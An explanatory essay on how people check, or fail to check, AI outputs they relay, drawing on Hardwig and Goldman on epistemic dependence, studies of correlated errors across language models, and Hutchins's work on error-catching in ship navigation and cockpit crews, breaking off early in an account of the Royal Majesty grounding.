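# Oversight when people relay AI outputs they cannot evaluate

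## What it means to pass on work one cannot check

People now routinely pass on work that an AI system did for them, such as a diagnosis, a legal brief, a program, a proof or a complaint to the council, and often they cannot tell whether it is right. People relied on work they could not check before AI, as when patients take pills they cannot assess or ministers sign papers their officials wrote. But AI has made such work very easy to produce, and it lets people pass on material from fields they never studied. Some of this material is used where mistakes matter. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI text or citations got into official or semi-official documents and embarrassed governments.

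In a smaller case, a member of the legislature in New Brunswick, Canada, read out an AI chatbot's writing prompt in the middle of a speech. Free Press Journal's *Caught On Mic* (2026) reports that the clip went viral. Any such episode raises the questions of who could have caught the error and who answers for it. Here the lawmaker could have caught it by reading the draft once beforehand, and was also the one ridiculed.

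Suppose the speech had contained a false figure for hospital waiting times instead of the stray prompt. The lawmaker would not have caught it by reading the draft. An official in the health department might have, but the lawmaker would still have had to answer for the mistake. When people use AI, the person who must answer for the work is often unable to check it.

*Relaying* an output means passing it on to someone who will act on it, without having produced it. *Evaluating* an output, or checking it, means judging whether it is correct without relying on the fact that the system produced it. *Sign-off* is a formal act, such as a signature or an approval, by which a person adopts an output as their own. *Accountability* means having to explain an outcome and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

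Sign-off settles fairly well who is accountable for an AI output, but it doesn't make that person able to check it. In *HAIF*, a proposal for running teams that use AI which has not been field-tested, Bara (2026) makes it a first principle that every AI output has a named human owner. Bara also recognises that organisations adopt AI to spare their most skilled people, yet checking the results requires those people's skills. A named owner without the skills can do little more than take the blame. In the extreme case, the owner is in what researchers call a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

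An *opaque output* is one whose correctness its recipient cannot judge, either from the output or from how it was made. An opaque system can still produce outputs that people can check. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. Nobody can say why the software did so, but anyone can see from the footage that the person carries no weapon. Whether an output is opaque also depends on the recipient, since a page of tax law may be clear to an accountant but not to the client.

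### Why a check goes missing

The most familiar reason people cannot check an AI's output is that they lack the skill. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice can read the whole reply and still not know whether the statute it cites applies.

Other people have the skill to check an output but lack the evidence. A cardiologist who receives a machine's conclusion without the scan is temporarily in roughly the same position as the tenant. Sometimes nobody can supply what is missing. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because a given user lacks the training or the system is too big to go through, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no user or developer can trace how they work.

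People may also be unable to check work because it takes too long. Bara's example is a 20-page report that takes seconds to generate and hours to validate. About half the emails to one British MP's office now involve AI in some form, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Guardian. The staff may be able to check any one of those emails, but they don't have time to check them all.

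Sometimes people don't try to check an AI's output, even when checking would be quick and require no legal training. An Australian firm, Inland Fireworks, wanted to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of its imported fireworks and asked ChatGPT how to lodge the application. ChatGPT gave a wrong email address. The firm sent its papers there the day before the deadline, and they never arrived. The commissioner refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time, so the fireworks will be destroyed, at an estimated cost to the firm of more than $100,000. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the commissioner said the case demonstrated the risk of relying on a chatbot without verification.

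Failing to try differs from the other reasons because the person could have checked the work but didn't. Telling the fireworks firm to be more careful might have worked, but it would not help the tenant, the cardiologist or the MP's staff, who need somebody to bring in another person, hand over the scan or cut the pile. The firm is also more open to blame, since people ordinarily blame one another for not doing what they could have done.

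Someone who cannot check, though, can still decline to sign, or can say plainly that nobody has checked. Inability excuses missing an error, but not letting the recipient believe that somebody looked. People who could check but don't try can also lose the ability. A person who has found a machine right two hundred times may start to use its advice as a substitute for looking (psychologists call this automation bias), and a skill that goes unused for long enough fades.

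### What a check is worth

A little arithmetic shows when a human check accomplishes anything. The numbers are invented, for illustration only. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that the checker rejects a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the checker rejects a right one. Among the outputs that the checker accepts, the share that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *d*) / (*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*))

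If 2,000 outputs have an error rate of *e* = 5%, 100 are wrong and 1,900 are right. A checker that rejects *d* = 60% of the wrong outputs and *f* = 5% of the right ones throws out 60 wrong outputs and 95 right ones. That leaves 40 wrong outputs among 1,845, or about 2.2%, which is less than half the original error rate.

A reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong might still reject 30% of the same pile, feeling that a conscientious reviewer ought to send some things back. With *d* = *f* = 30%, 70 wrong outputs and 1,330 right ones get through. The error share is 70 in 1,400, or 5%, the same as before the review, so an approved output is no more likely to be right than one picked from the original pile. The same holds whenever *d* equals *f*, including when the reviewer approves everything. If the reviewer misses smoothly written errors but rejects clumsy, correct answers, *d* drops below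 *f* and the error share rises. At *d* = 20% and *f* = 30%, about 5.7% of accepted outputs are wrong.

Even the good checker was mistaken in 95 of 155 rejections. Suppose the AI system improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, and the checker stays the same. The checker now rejects 12 wrong outputs and 99 right ones, so almost nine in ten rejections are mistaken. A manager might understandably start to find the checker tiresome. Bara describes something close to this as an adoption paradox, in which the discipline of checking an AI becomes harder to justify as the AI becomes more capable.

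The recipient of a signed document normally sees none of these quantities. A signature looks the same whatever *d* and *f* were.

### Relying on what one cannot check

Relying on others can still be sensible, and the standard defence of it comes from the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig started from the observation that he believed many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. In his account of such beliefs, one person, B, has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig held that B's belief can be rational even if B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, and cannot assess or even understand A's evidence.

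His main argument is that if rational belief required having the evidence oneself, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, because nobody could learn everything known that bears on their beliefs. A society would also become less rational as it came to know more. He also thought that people who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested opinions. So a sensible layperson defers to experts, unless there is reason to think that the expert is lying or has a stake in the answer.

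Experts also rely on each other for work they cannot check. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors that measured short-lived particles. Around 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then shared the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

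Hardwig held that a chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, because B's reasons concern A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A client who receives a brief from a lawyer assumes that the chain ends with the lawyer, or with a colleague the lawyer asked. If the lawyer relayed an AI output, the chain continues to the system, and it is not clear that it ends anywhere. Nobody can trace a particular sentence of output to a person who knew it was true, even though some of the people who wrote the model's training texts did have evidence. It is probably more workable to treat the system like a thermometer, which has no reasons but may have a good record. B then needs evidence that the system is reliable, and the client needs to be told that the lawyer consulted an instrument rather than a person who had the evidence.

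### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig conceded too much by describing the layperson's trust as blind. He asked how a novice could justifiably believe one of two rival experts over the other while remaining a novice, and listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from further experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Someone holding an AI output has a slightly different problem, since they usually face a single answer and have to decide whether to pass it on, but the five sources apply well enough to be worth trying.

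Hearing experts argue helps novices less than one would hope, because novices can seldom judge the premises. Goldman suggested that they might instead go by how the debate went, for example whether one side kept producing rebuttals that the other could not meet. He warned that quick and smooth replies are a doubtful sign, because people can be coached to give them. Language models produce smooth replies easily. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 expert-reviewed questions to 15 models that had no internet access. No model scored above 0.451 for correctness, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with an expert's reference answer. On the written answers, the models that stuck most closely to the question tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46), so a layperson who chose among them by how responsive they sounded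 would have tended to pick a less correct one.

A non-lawyer can check one part of the models' answers by looking up whether the legal provisions they cite exist. Only about half of the cited provisions were correct, and the others were the wrong provision or did not exist. Goldman would call a provision's existence an exoteric matter, meaning one that people outside the field can check. Whether the provision supports the conclusion is esoteric, so the non-lawyer still cannot judge it.

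The test people most naturally use is to ask several models, say three chatbots, and relax if they agree. Goldman's analysis shows that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. This is the *d* = *f* result in another form. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, for example, a thousand of them add no evidence to the guru's word, even if the guru is very reliable. The same applies if a second, equally able checker reviews the 1,845 outputs that the good checker accepted. If the two make their mistakes independently, the share of errors among the outputs both accept falls from 2.2% to about 0.9%. If the second misses whatever the first missed and otherwise agrees, the share stays at 2.2%. The novice therefore needs an *independent check*, one that would not fail for the same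 reason as the thing it checks.

AI models fall somewhere between the guru's followers and independent witnesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third if they had been guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

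In the Colombian study, the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The average model scored about 75%, so a novice who didn't know which model was best would have gained from the vote. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help therefore seems too strong. But the vote produced less than half the gain expected from 15 independent models of that average accuracy, whose majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

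Choosing models that differ from one another makes their failures somewhat more independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used text compression to measure how differently 38 models put their responses together. After correction for chance, the most dissimilar pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar pairs, though still more than chance would produce. Differences in what the responses meant, which are what a reader would notice, had practically no effect on shared failure.

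Agreement among models can also be weaker evidence that they are right than it looks. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models sorted 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions by the kind of mistake the student was making. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the final human judgment at only 0.52 to 0.60. They also agreed with one another more than the two human raters did before discussing their differences, so an onlooker judging by agreement alone would have thought the models more reliable. The sensible way to use a second model is the one in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), where disagreement sends a case to a human specialist but agreement does not close the case.

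For AI systems, credentials are mostly benchmark scores. These are decent for ranking models: Manrique and colleagues found that multiple-choice results put models in almost the same order as the quality of their written legal answers did (a rank correlation of 0.94). But the scores are a poor guide to how far to trust any one model, because a model can recognise the right option far more often than it can write a sound answer. Scores also depend on who does the grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, especially those from the same provider.

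Interests and biases help a novice less in judging an AI's answers than in judging a human expert's. Goldman cites a comparison of cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A reader who knows who paid for a study can discount its conclusions. An AI company's interest in its product looking good is a reason to discount the company's own test results, but it applies equally to every answer the product gives, so it doesn't help anyone identify the bad ones. Goldman worried more about biases shared by a whole field, because consulting another member of the field will not expose them. In Spiro (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three older models from three companies forecast 568 yes-or-no questions, and all three leaned towards "yes", a bias that comparing them with each other would not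 have revealed.

Goldman's preferred evidence of expertise was a track record. In 2000, an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right shows their expertise to people who have none. Spiro's forecasting questions can be checked in the same way, because each one eventually had a clear answer. On the usual measure of forecasting error, the three models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and the human forecasters on the site that supplied the questions scored 0.08. A reader needs no expertise in geopolitics or economics to see that the human forecasters were more accurate.

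Even so, a track record is good evidence only if the system hadn't already seen the answers. Some of Spiro's questions had closed before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen how they turned out. Leaving out the suspicious 27% worsened the models' scores to between 0.21 and 0.25, though this probably overcorrects, since the questions left out were those that all three models had confidently got right. Records also go out of date, because, as Wood and Rebera point out, developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, and the record then describes the earlier version. And plenty of AI work is never tested by an event, as an eclipse tests a prediction. For example, nobody discovers a badly drafted clause in a contract if the parties never quarrel.

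A good record provides an estimate of *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong, but doesn't show which ones are wrong. Someone who relays an output because of such a record may be acting reasonably, in the way Hardwig defended, and still have a *d* of zero, so if the output is wrong, someone else has to catch it.

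## Ship and cockpit crews in which no one person does the whole calculation

Navigators on a large ship routinely pass on numbers that they don't evaluate, and someone else in the team usually catches the wrong ones. Much of what researchers know about how this works comes from Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist. In November 1980 he was aboard a US Navy ship to study its steam plant crew when he went up to the bridge for some air and became interested in the navigators. He began studying them in earnest in 1984, as a civilian scientist at a Navy research laboratory who had also navigated racing yachts. Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he set out to study how individuals think at work, and that he realized how much it mattered that several people shared the thinking only after his first study period at sea.

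His approach became known as *distributed cognition*, the study of remembering, calculating and similar processes as the work of a whole group with its tools. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) describes three ways such work can be spread: across the members of a group, between people and the objects they use, and across time, when something done earlier changes a later task. For example, a person who writes a shopping list on Monday can read it on Friday instead of having to remember what to buy.

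### A position fix, step by step

On the open sea one person can usually do a ship's navigation alone. Near land, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, the calculations can be too much for any individual, so a team takes over. On the ship in Hutchins's book, as Charles Bazerman summarises it in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), up to ten people worked out the ship's position about every three minutes. Each round is a *fix cycle*, and it goes roughly like this:

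1. A team member gives the signal over the intercom. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, point telescopic sights at three landmarks that the team has already chosen.
2. Each bearing taker reads the landmark's bearing from a scale in the sight. The bearing is the landmark's direction in degrees, clockwise from north, and the bearing taker reports it as three digits, such as "one two zero".
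3. A recorder on the bridge writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter sets each bearing on a protractor with a long arm, lines the arm up with the landmark on the chart, and draws a pencil line. The ship must be somewhere on that line.
5. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, which the plotter takes as the ship's position.

Meanwhile somebody else measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise.

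Two lines are enough to give a position, since they cross at one point, and the third exposes mistakes. Suppose a landmark is two nautical miles away and the bearing taker misreads its bearing by 3 degrees. The line for that landmark will pass about 210 yards to one side of the ship. The other two lines still cross in the right place, so the triangle formed by the three lines gets visibly bigger. With only two lines, the same mistake would have moved the crossing to the wrong place with no sign of an error.

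The bearing takers can relay a bearing without knowing any of this. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observe that it may be no more to them than "a string of three digits". The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction to draw the line, and so checks the bearings by plotting them, without having to decide to.

### Why the team catches nearly every error

Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships during real operations and recorded some of them on audio and video. The teams made errors at surprisingly high rates but caught and corrected virtually all of them themselves, so someone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected that there were many. The paper gives no count of errors made or missed. The observers may also have overlooked some mistakes, though Hutchins's years of navigating and the recordings probably kept that to a minimum.

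The errors were frequent partly because the teams were always training someone. Experienced sailors leave, new ones arrive, and people can only learn to work together by doing it.

A group of people who make many mistakes can still be very good at catching them if its members miss different ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four people notices 60% of errors, and that each person's lapses are independent of the others'. An error then gets past all four about 2.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

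Seifert and Hutchins concluded that catching an error takes four things. People need *access* to the mistake, or to some sign of it. They need *knowledge* of the process, or at least an *expectation* about the right result, so that they can see the mistake conflicts with it. They have to pay *attention*. And their *perspective*, which depends largely on their job, affects which mistakes they notice.

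The plotter has all four. The recorder reads the numbers out, the plotter knows how people take bearings, the plotting demands attention, and the plotter thinks of bearings as directions, while the bearing taker thinks of them as digits. Other members of the team catch many errors by watching or overhearing their neighbours, so it helps if people work where others can see them. Under the stress of a heavy workload, people make more errors and have less attention to spare for noticing other people's.

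The plotter knows how bearings go wrong because the plotter used to take them. Newcomers start with the simplest jobs, gathering data, and later move on to processing it. They move through the jobs in the same order as the data, so whoever receives a number has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins thought that this match was not a necessary feature of such teams and that apparently no one had intended it. Hutchins argued in a 1990 chapter, summarised in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, that the way knowledge was spread across the team made it very robust when one part failed.

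Having done the job also helps people work out why an answer is wrong. In one case Seifert and Hutchins describe, a ship was directly west of the harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by 16:00. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. If the ship makes 10 knots and is already 10 nautical miles out, that mark is 40 miles from the harbour, and the ship would need all four hours just to get home from there. The right method is to set aside the one hour the ship needs to get back from its current position and spend half of the remaining three going west. The ship then turns round at 13:30, 25 miles out, and arrives at 16:00. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected to the mark. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that such a person can see that the novice has solved a more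 familiar problem, how far the ship is from some point, and can fit the explanation to that.

Some ships add an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculating and only monitors how the others work and how good the result is. The evaluator can consider whether the answer fits the physical world, which people busy with their own part of the calculation may overlook. But the team then has one fewer skilled person calculating, so it may make more errors, and the evaluator often finds an error later than someone doing the calculation would have. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify this trade-off. Of the roles on a ship, the evaluator's is the most like that of a person appointed to review an organisation's AI output, except that the evaluator is qualified to do the work under review.

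Asking bearing takers to think about their readings could catch errors, but it could also bias the readings. If a ship is heading north, a landmark off its right side has to be roughly to the east, so a reading of 270, which is due west, cannot be right. Bearing takers know enough to notice this, but they often don't, because they are just reading a meter. Seifert and Hutchins proposed giving them a display of the full circle of directions to remind them what the numbers mean, but warned that people who know what reading to expect may be more inclined to see it. A bearing taker who doesn't know where the ship should be cannot adjust the reading to fit, so the relayed number is valuable partly because the person relaying it isn't thinking about it. From computer simulations of groups, Hutchins similarly concluded that more communication is not always better.

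The Navy also had a more independent check. A contributor to *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on a mariners' forum, saw the work on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 and thought Hutchins described it accurately. The contributor added that a second team elsewhere in the ship plotted the position by radar at the same time. A bearing taker's misreading would not affect that plot.

### When the gyrocompass failed

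The bearings normally all depend on the gyrocompass, which finds true north without using the earth's magnetism. Hutchins happened to be filming on the bridge when a large ship's main gyrocompass failed as it entered a narrow channel. Hutchins (2007) describes what the team did next. They could no longer read a landmark's true bearing directly. They had to measure its direction relative to the ship's heading and then calculate:

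true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The compass heading here comes from the magnetic compass. Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north at the ship's location. Deviation is a small error caused by the compass's magnetic surroundings on the ship. It changes with the ship's heading, and the crew keeps a table of it near the compass.

The team left out deviation. In an invented example, a compass heading of 225, a variation of 14 and a relative bearing of 241 add up to 480, which is 120 after subtracting 360. If the deviation is 3, the right answer is 123. The team tried different ways of doing the sum and plotted 38 lines, all without including deviation.

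The plotter could see from the triangles that something was wrong. He swore about their size and tried to work out which of the three bearings was off. All three were off, by the same amount and for the same reason. He tried turning two of the lines slightly clockwise with his plotting tool, which would have made the triangle smaller. While setting up the third, he suddenly stopped, went to look at the deviation table, and came back saying "add three to everything". That produced the small triangle he wanted. Hutchins thinks the feel of turning the tool clockwise helped give the plotter the idea, though he calls this speculation.

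A colleague asked whether they were adding three because they were now taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, they were adding it because the ship was heading southwest. If the colleague had kept his own explanation, he would have added three correctly until the ship turned, and then kept adding three after the deviation had changed.

The team was also somewhat lucky that the triangles grew at all. If all three bearings are wrong by the same angle and the ship is on the circle that passes through the three landmarks, the lines still meet at a single point, and the plotter would have had a perfect-looking fix in the wrong place. So three bearings that rely on the same compass are only partly independent checks on each other, as are three chatbots with similar training. A depth reading would be a better check on the compass because it is taken without the compass.

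The team also had to divide up the new arithmetic, but nobody really decided who would do which part. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that after a rather chaotic search the team settled into a stable arrangement that looked, in retrospect, like the work of a good designer. But much of the division arose without reflection, as individuals adjusted to what seemed needed at their own station. Hutchins argues that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. It is therefore hard to learn what makes such a team competent by asking its members, since they may not know which of their habits its competence depends on.

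### Setting the speeds for a landing

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins found the same kind of arrangement in aircraft cockpits, which have only two pilots. The paper follows the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, as they prepare to land. An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so to fly slowly enough to land, the crew has to extend slats and flaps, movable parts that enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. Flying below that speed risks a stall, a sudden loss of lift that can kill everyone aboard if it happens near the ground. Extending everything early would avoid the problem but strain the flaps.

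About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew isn't very busy, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight display, which in Hutchins's example shows 121,600 lb. A booklet contains a card for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 lb, and the pilot opens it at 122,000 lb. The card lists the speeds for that weight, and the crew marks four of them:

| Marker | Wing setting |
|---|---|
| 227 knots | slats and flaps retracted |
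| 177 knots | slats extended |
| 152 knots | slats extended, flaps at 15 degrees |
| 128 knots | landing speed, slats extended, flaps at 40 degrees |

The pilot who is not flying puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot who is flying repeats them back. Each pilot slides four plastic markers around the edge of their own airspeed dial to those speeds. Later, as the needle falls towards a marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting. The other pilot checks that the speed is suitable and moves the lever. During the final approach, they compare their markers with each other's and with the card.

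This procedure catches some mistakes much better than others. If one pilot puts a marker in the wrong place, comparing the two dials will reveal it. But if the pilot opened the booklet at the wrong card, both dials will match each other and the card, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. The pilots then have to notice that the weight printed on the card doesn't match the weight display, which is only a few inches above the card's usual place. If the weight display itself is wrong, that comparison fails too, and the error will be caught only if one of the pilots finds the speeds odd for the flight.

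None of these comparisons tests whether 227 knots is the right speed for that weight. The pilots take it from the card, much as a layperson takes a figure from an expert. They have more reason to trust it than somebody with a fresh AI answer, though, because the figures on the card stay valid for the working life of the plane. Engineers can check them once and thousands of crews can rely on the result. An AI model usually writes a new answer for each request, and nobody has checked that answer.

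Hutchins claims that the cockpit remembers the speeds, and that the pilots' own memories are only part of how it does so. He argues that the markers do nothing for the pilot's memory, although people usually call them a memory aid. A pilot could forget the number 152 and still call for the flaps at the right time, because the job is now to see whether a needle is near a marker. Hutchins defines memory as a state that the crew creates inside the cockpit, saves, and uses later to organise what they do. The markers fit that definition, and an interruption is less likely to disturb them than to make a pilot forget the number.

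Some of the helpful features are accidental. An additional orange marker shows the target speed, and its base spans about ten knots on the dial, so pilots can tell whether they are within five knots of the target by seeing whether the needle points at any part of the base. An engineer who had written the specifications for a similar instrument on a Boeing told Hutchins that they didn't state the base's width.

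Whether or not we call this "memory", people who redesign the equipment can remove a safeguard that they didn't know was there. Hollan and colleagues report that when manufacturers replaced the round airspeed dials with digital strips, they inadvertently took away features that pilots had been using. The Boeing 737-700 later went back to a picture of the old dial on a screen. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) use the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty to argue that automation changes the nature of a crew's work. An office that has an AI model write its first drafts could lose a similar safeguard, because the junior employee who used to write them may also have been the one who noticed when a client's figures didn't add up.

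The cockpit study is better evidence of crews' opportunities to catch errors than of how often they take them. Hutchins calls it a "somewhat stylized account". It follows an airline's manual, although he had also observed more than 100 flights and had never seen a crew fail to set the speeds. He says the number of extra checks pilots make may depend on how much time they have and whether they feel things are going well. Experimenters have since tested in the laboratory whether a second pilot catches what the first one misses.

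### The person in the Chinese room

Hutchins used the gap between what a group can do and what its members can do individually to reinterpret a thought experiment known as the Chinese Room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, John Searle introduced it in 1980 to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the instructions to send back symbols that they read as good answers. Searle argued that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because the person does everything a computer would do and still understands no Chinese.

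In the last chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins treats the Chinese room as a small version of a ship's bridge. He finds it ordinary that the room as a whole can answer questions in Chinese when the person in it can't. In his guide for readers of the chapter, UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, he writes that cognitive scientists have wrongly assumed that a social system has the same cognitive properties as the people who take part in it. He calls this assumption a category error in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*.

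Searle had a reply to this kind of argument, which *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (National Humanities Center, 2009) describes but disagrees with. He said the book and the boxes don't understand Chinese any more than the person does, so counting them in changes nothing essential. That is a fair reply to the claim that the room *understands* Chinese, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that the room can *answer questions* in Chinese, which Searle's story assumes. The weaker claim is enough here, because a patient with a wrong prescription needs someone to spot the mistake, whether or not the system understands anything.

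Suppose the book of instructions contains a misprint, and the room's answer to a question about a medicine gives ten times the proper dose. The person in the room will copy it out as carefully as every other answer. This person has access to the error and may be paying full attention, but doesn't know Chinese and has no expectation about the dose. On the ship, the plotter would probably have noticed a wrong bearing. Both the room and the ship's team can do things that an individual member can't, but only the ship's team can catch its own mistakes. Calling a system competent may mean that it usually gets things right or that it catches its errors, and a system can be good at one without the other. Someone who relays AI output without understanding it is in the same position as the person in the room, except that their name is often on the answer.

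Critics have also questioned how far the idea of a thinking system should go. Some philosophers hold that a notebook or a chart can be part of a person's thinking. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, points out that distributed cognition involves further claims that these philosophers may not want to accept, including that the focus should shift from living organisms to larger systems of people and equipment. One can grant that the chart is part of the plotter's thinking and still deny that the bridge thinks. Hutchins has conceded that his book gave a "profoundly incomplete answer" to how such abilities arise from people's interaction with one another and with their tools, and that it contained very little about the navigators themselves.

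It is also unclear where the system ends. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, who admired the book, complained in his part of the 1996 symposium that Hutchins treated the world outside the ship as if it were simply there. Latour noted that the landmarks the sailors use are on the shore because of the map, and that the same body of engineers and cartographers put them there. If the system can stretch that far, someone could defend almost any output by saying that the competence is somewhere in the system. For instance, an AI model's training data includes the work of many excellent doctors, but those doctors will not see the prescription. A patient is safer only if a particular person who could catch the error sees it in time.

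Even a complete account of how a team gets its answers would not settle who is accountable for them. Latour touched on this when he argued that Hutchins was naive to expect better evidence to win over psychologists. In his view, psychology exists to place thinking inside an individual mind that has consciousness and responsibility. Whether or not he is right about psychology, there is a practical difficulty. An inquiry into a collision can describe how ten people and a chart produced a wrong position, but it can hold only the people accountable.

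Navy rules make the commanding officer responsible for the ship's safe navigation, whoever made the mistake. That seems reasonably fair on a ship, because the captain commands people who can check one another. University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, which draws on Hutchins's fieldwork, describes how navigation staff move up through increasingly difficult and responsible roles, which enables them to supervise and advise the people below them. In an office where the person in charge can neither check the work nor call on anyone who can, the same rule would put that person in a moral crumple zone.

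Sailors also have a strong reason to be careful, since a bearing taker who causes a grounding is aboard when it happens. Bazerman observes that everyone's welfare aboard depends on each person doing their assigned job attentively. Many people who relay AI output don't share the risk in this way. For example, someone who passes on a chatbot's advice about an eviction is usually not the one who would lose the flat.

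### When nobody on the team has done the model's job

Seifert and Hutchins studied people working with pencils and charts, so applying their four conditions to AI is an extrapolation. In a small charity with no lawyer, for example, the manager might ask an AI model to draft an employment contract. A colleague might then read it through and a trustee might sign it, though none of the three has ever drafted a contract.

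The people at the charity can all read the contract but see little of how the model arrived at it, whereas a ship's navigators overhear one another throughout the calculation and can object halfway. Reading the finished contract is enough to catch a misspelt name or the wrong start date, but an unlawful dismissal clause may look just like a lawful one.

Knowledge is the condition the charity clearly doesn't meet, because nobody there has worked their way up through the jobs that produce a contract. But the manager knows what salary and hours the new employee agreed to, and can compare those with the draft. A depth reading could provide the same kind of check on a ship. If the chart shows 20 fathoms of water at the plotted position and the instrument shows six, even someone who knows nothing about bearings can see that the position must be wrong. The charity would benefit from writing down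 what it expects before it reads the draft, though this will help only with the terms it knows about.

Even an experienced employment lawyer would have only part of the plotter's advantage. The lawyer has drafted contracts and remembers the mistakes beginners make, but an AI model may make different ones, such as citing a provision that doesn't exist in an otherwise polished paragraph. A lawyer who reads the draft as if a trainee had written it might look for errors in the wrong places.

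People at the charity could read the draft closely, but their work doesn't force them to, in the way that drawing a line forces a plotter to use the bearing. A trustee can sign a contract without reading it. The charity could partly fix this by giving someone a task that goes wrong if the draft is wrong. For example, entering the pay terms into the payroll software might reveal that the monthly and annual figures don't match, though it wouldn't reveal a problem with the dismissal clause.

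Three people from the same office who read the same draft for the same purpose will probably see it in much the same way. The new employee would see it differently, and might be the first to notice that the contract doesn't mention holidays. A second AI model may add less than the charity hopes, because Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistake.

Seifert and Hutchins say their conditions are necessary for detecting an error. If they are right, the charity will almost certainly miss the unlawful clause, even if it adds more readers with no legal knowledge. An employment lawyer might catch it in an hour.

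A law firm is in a better position, at least for now. Its partners drafted contracts when they were junior, so they can check what a model drafts. But Seifert and Hutchins point out that a team has to train its replacements as well as do its work, and the Navy got its plotters by letting novices take bearings and make mistakes. If the firm gives all of its junior drafting to a model, the people who replace the partners may never have drafted a contract. To avoid this, the firm would have to keep some drafting for its trainees, even when the model could do it faster and with fewer mistakes.

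## The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston, about 677 nautical miles away. The following night it ran onto a shoal off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The weather was clear, the officers were experienced, and all the navigation equipment worked except one cable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

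### Thirty-four hours on the wrong position

The ship had two radio instruments for finding its position. A GPS receiver used satellites and was accurate to within 100 metres. Loran-C, an older system, used transmitters on land. The navigator tested both before departure, and half an hour into the voyage they agreed to within about a mile, which was normal near Bermuda.

At about 12:52 the cable from the GPS antenna came loose on the roof of the bridge, and within twenty minutes the satellite signal had gone for good. The cable ran exposed across the roof, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. Investigators never found out what pulled it loose, but Lützhöft and Dekker suggest a crew member may have tripped on it while lowering the flags.

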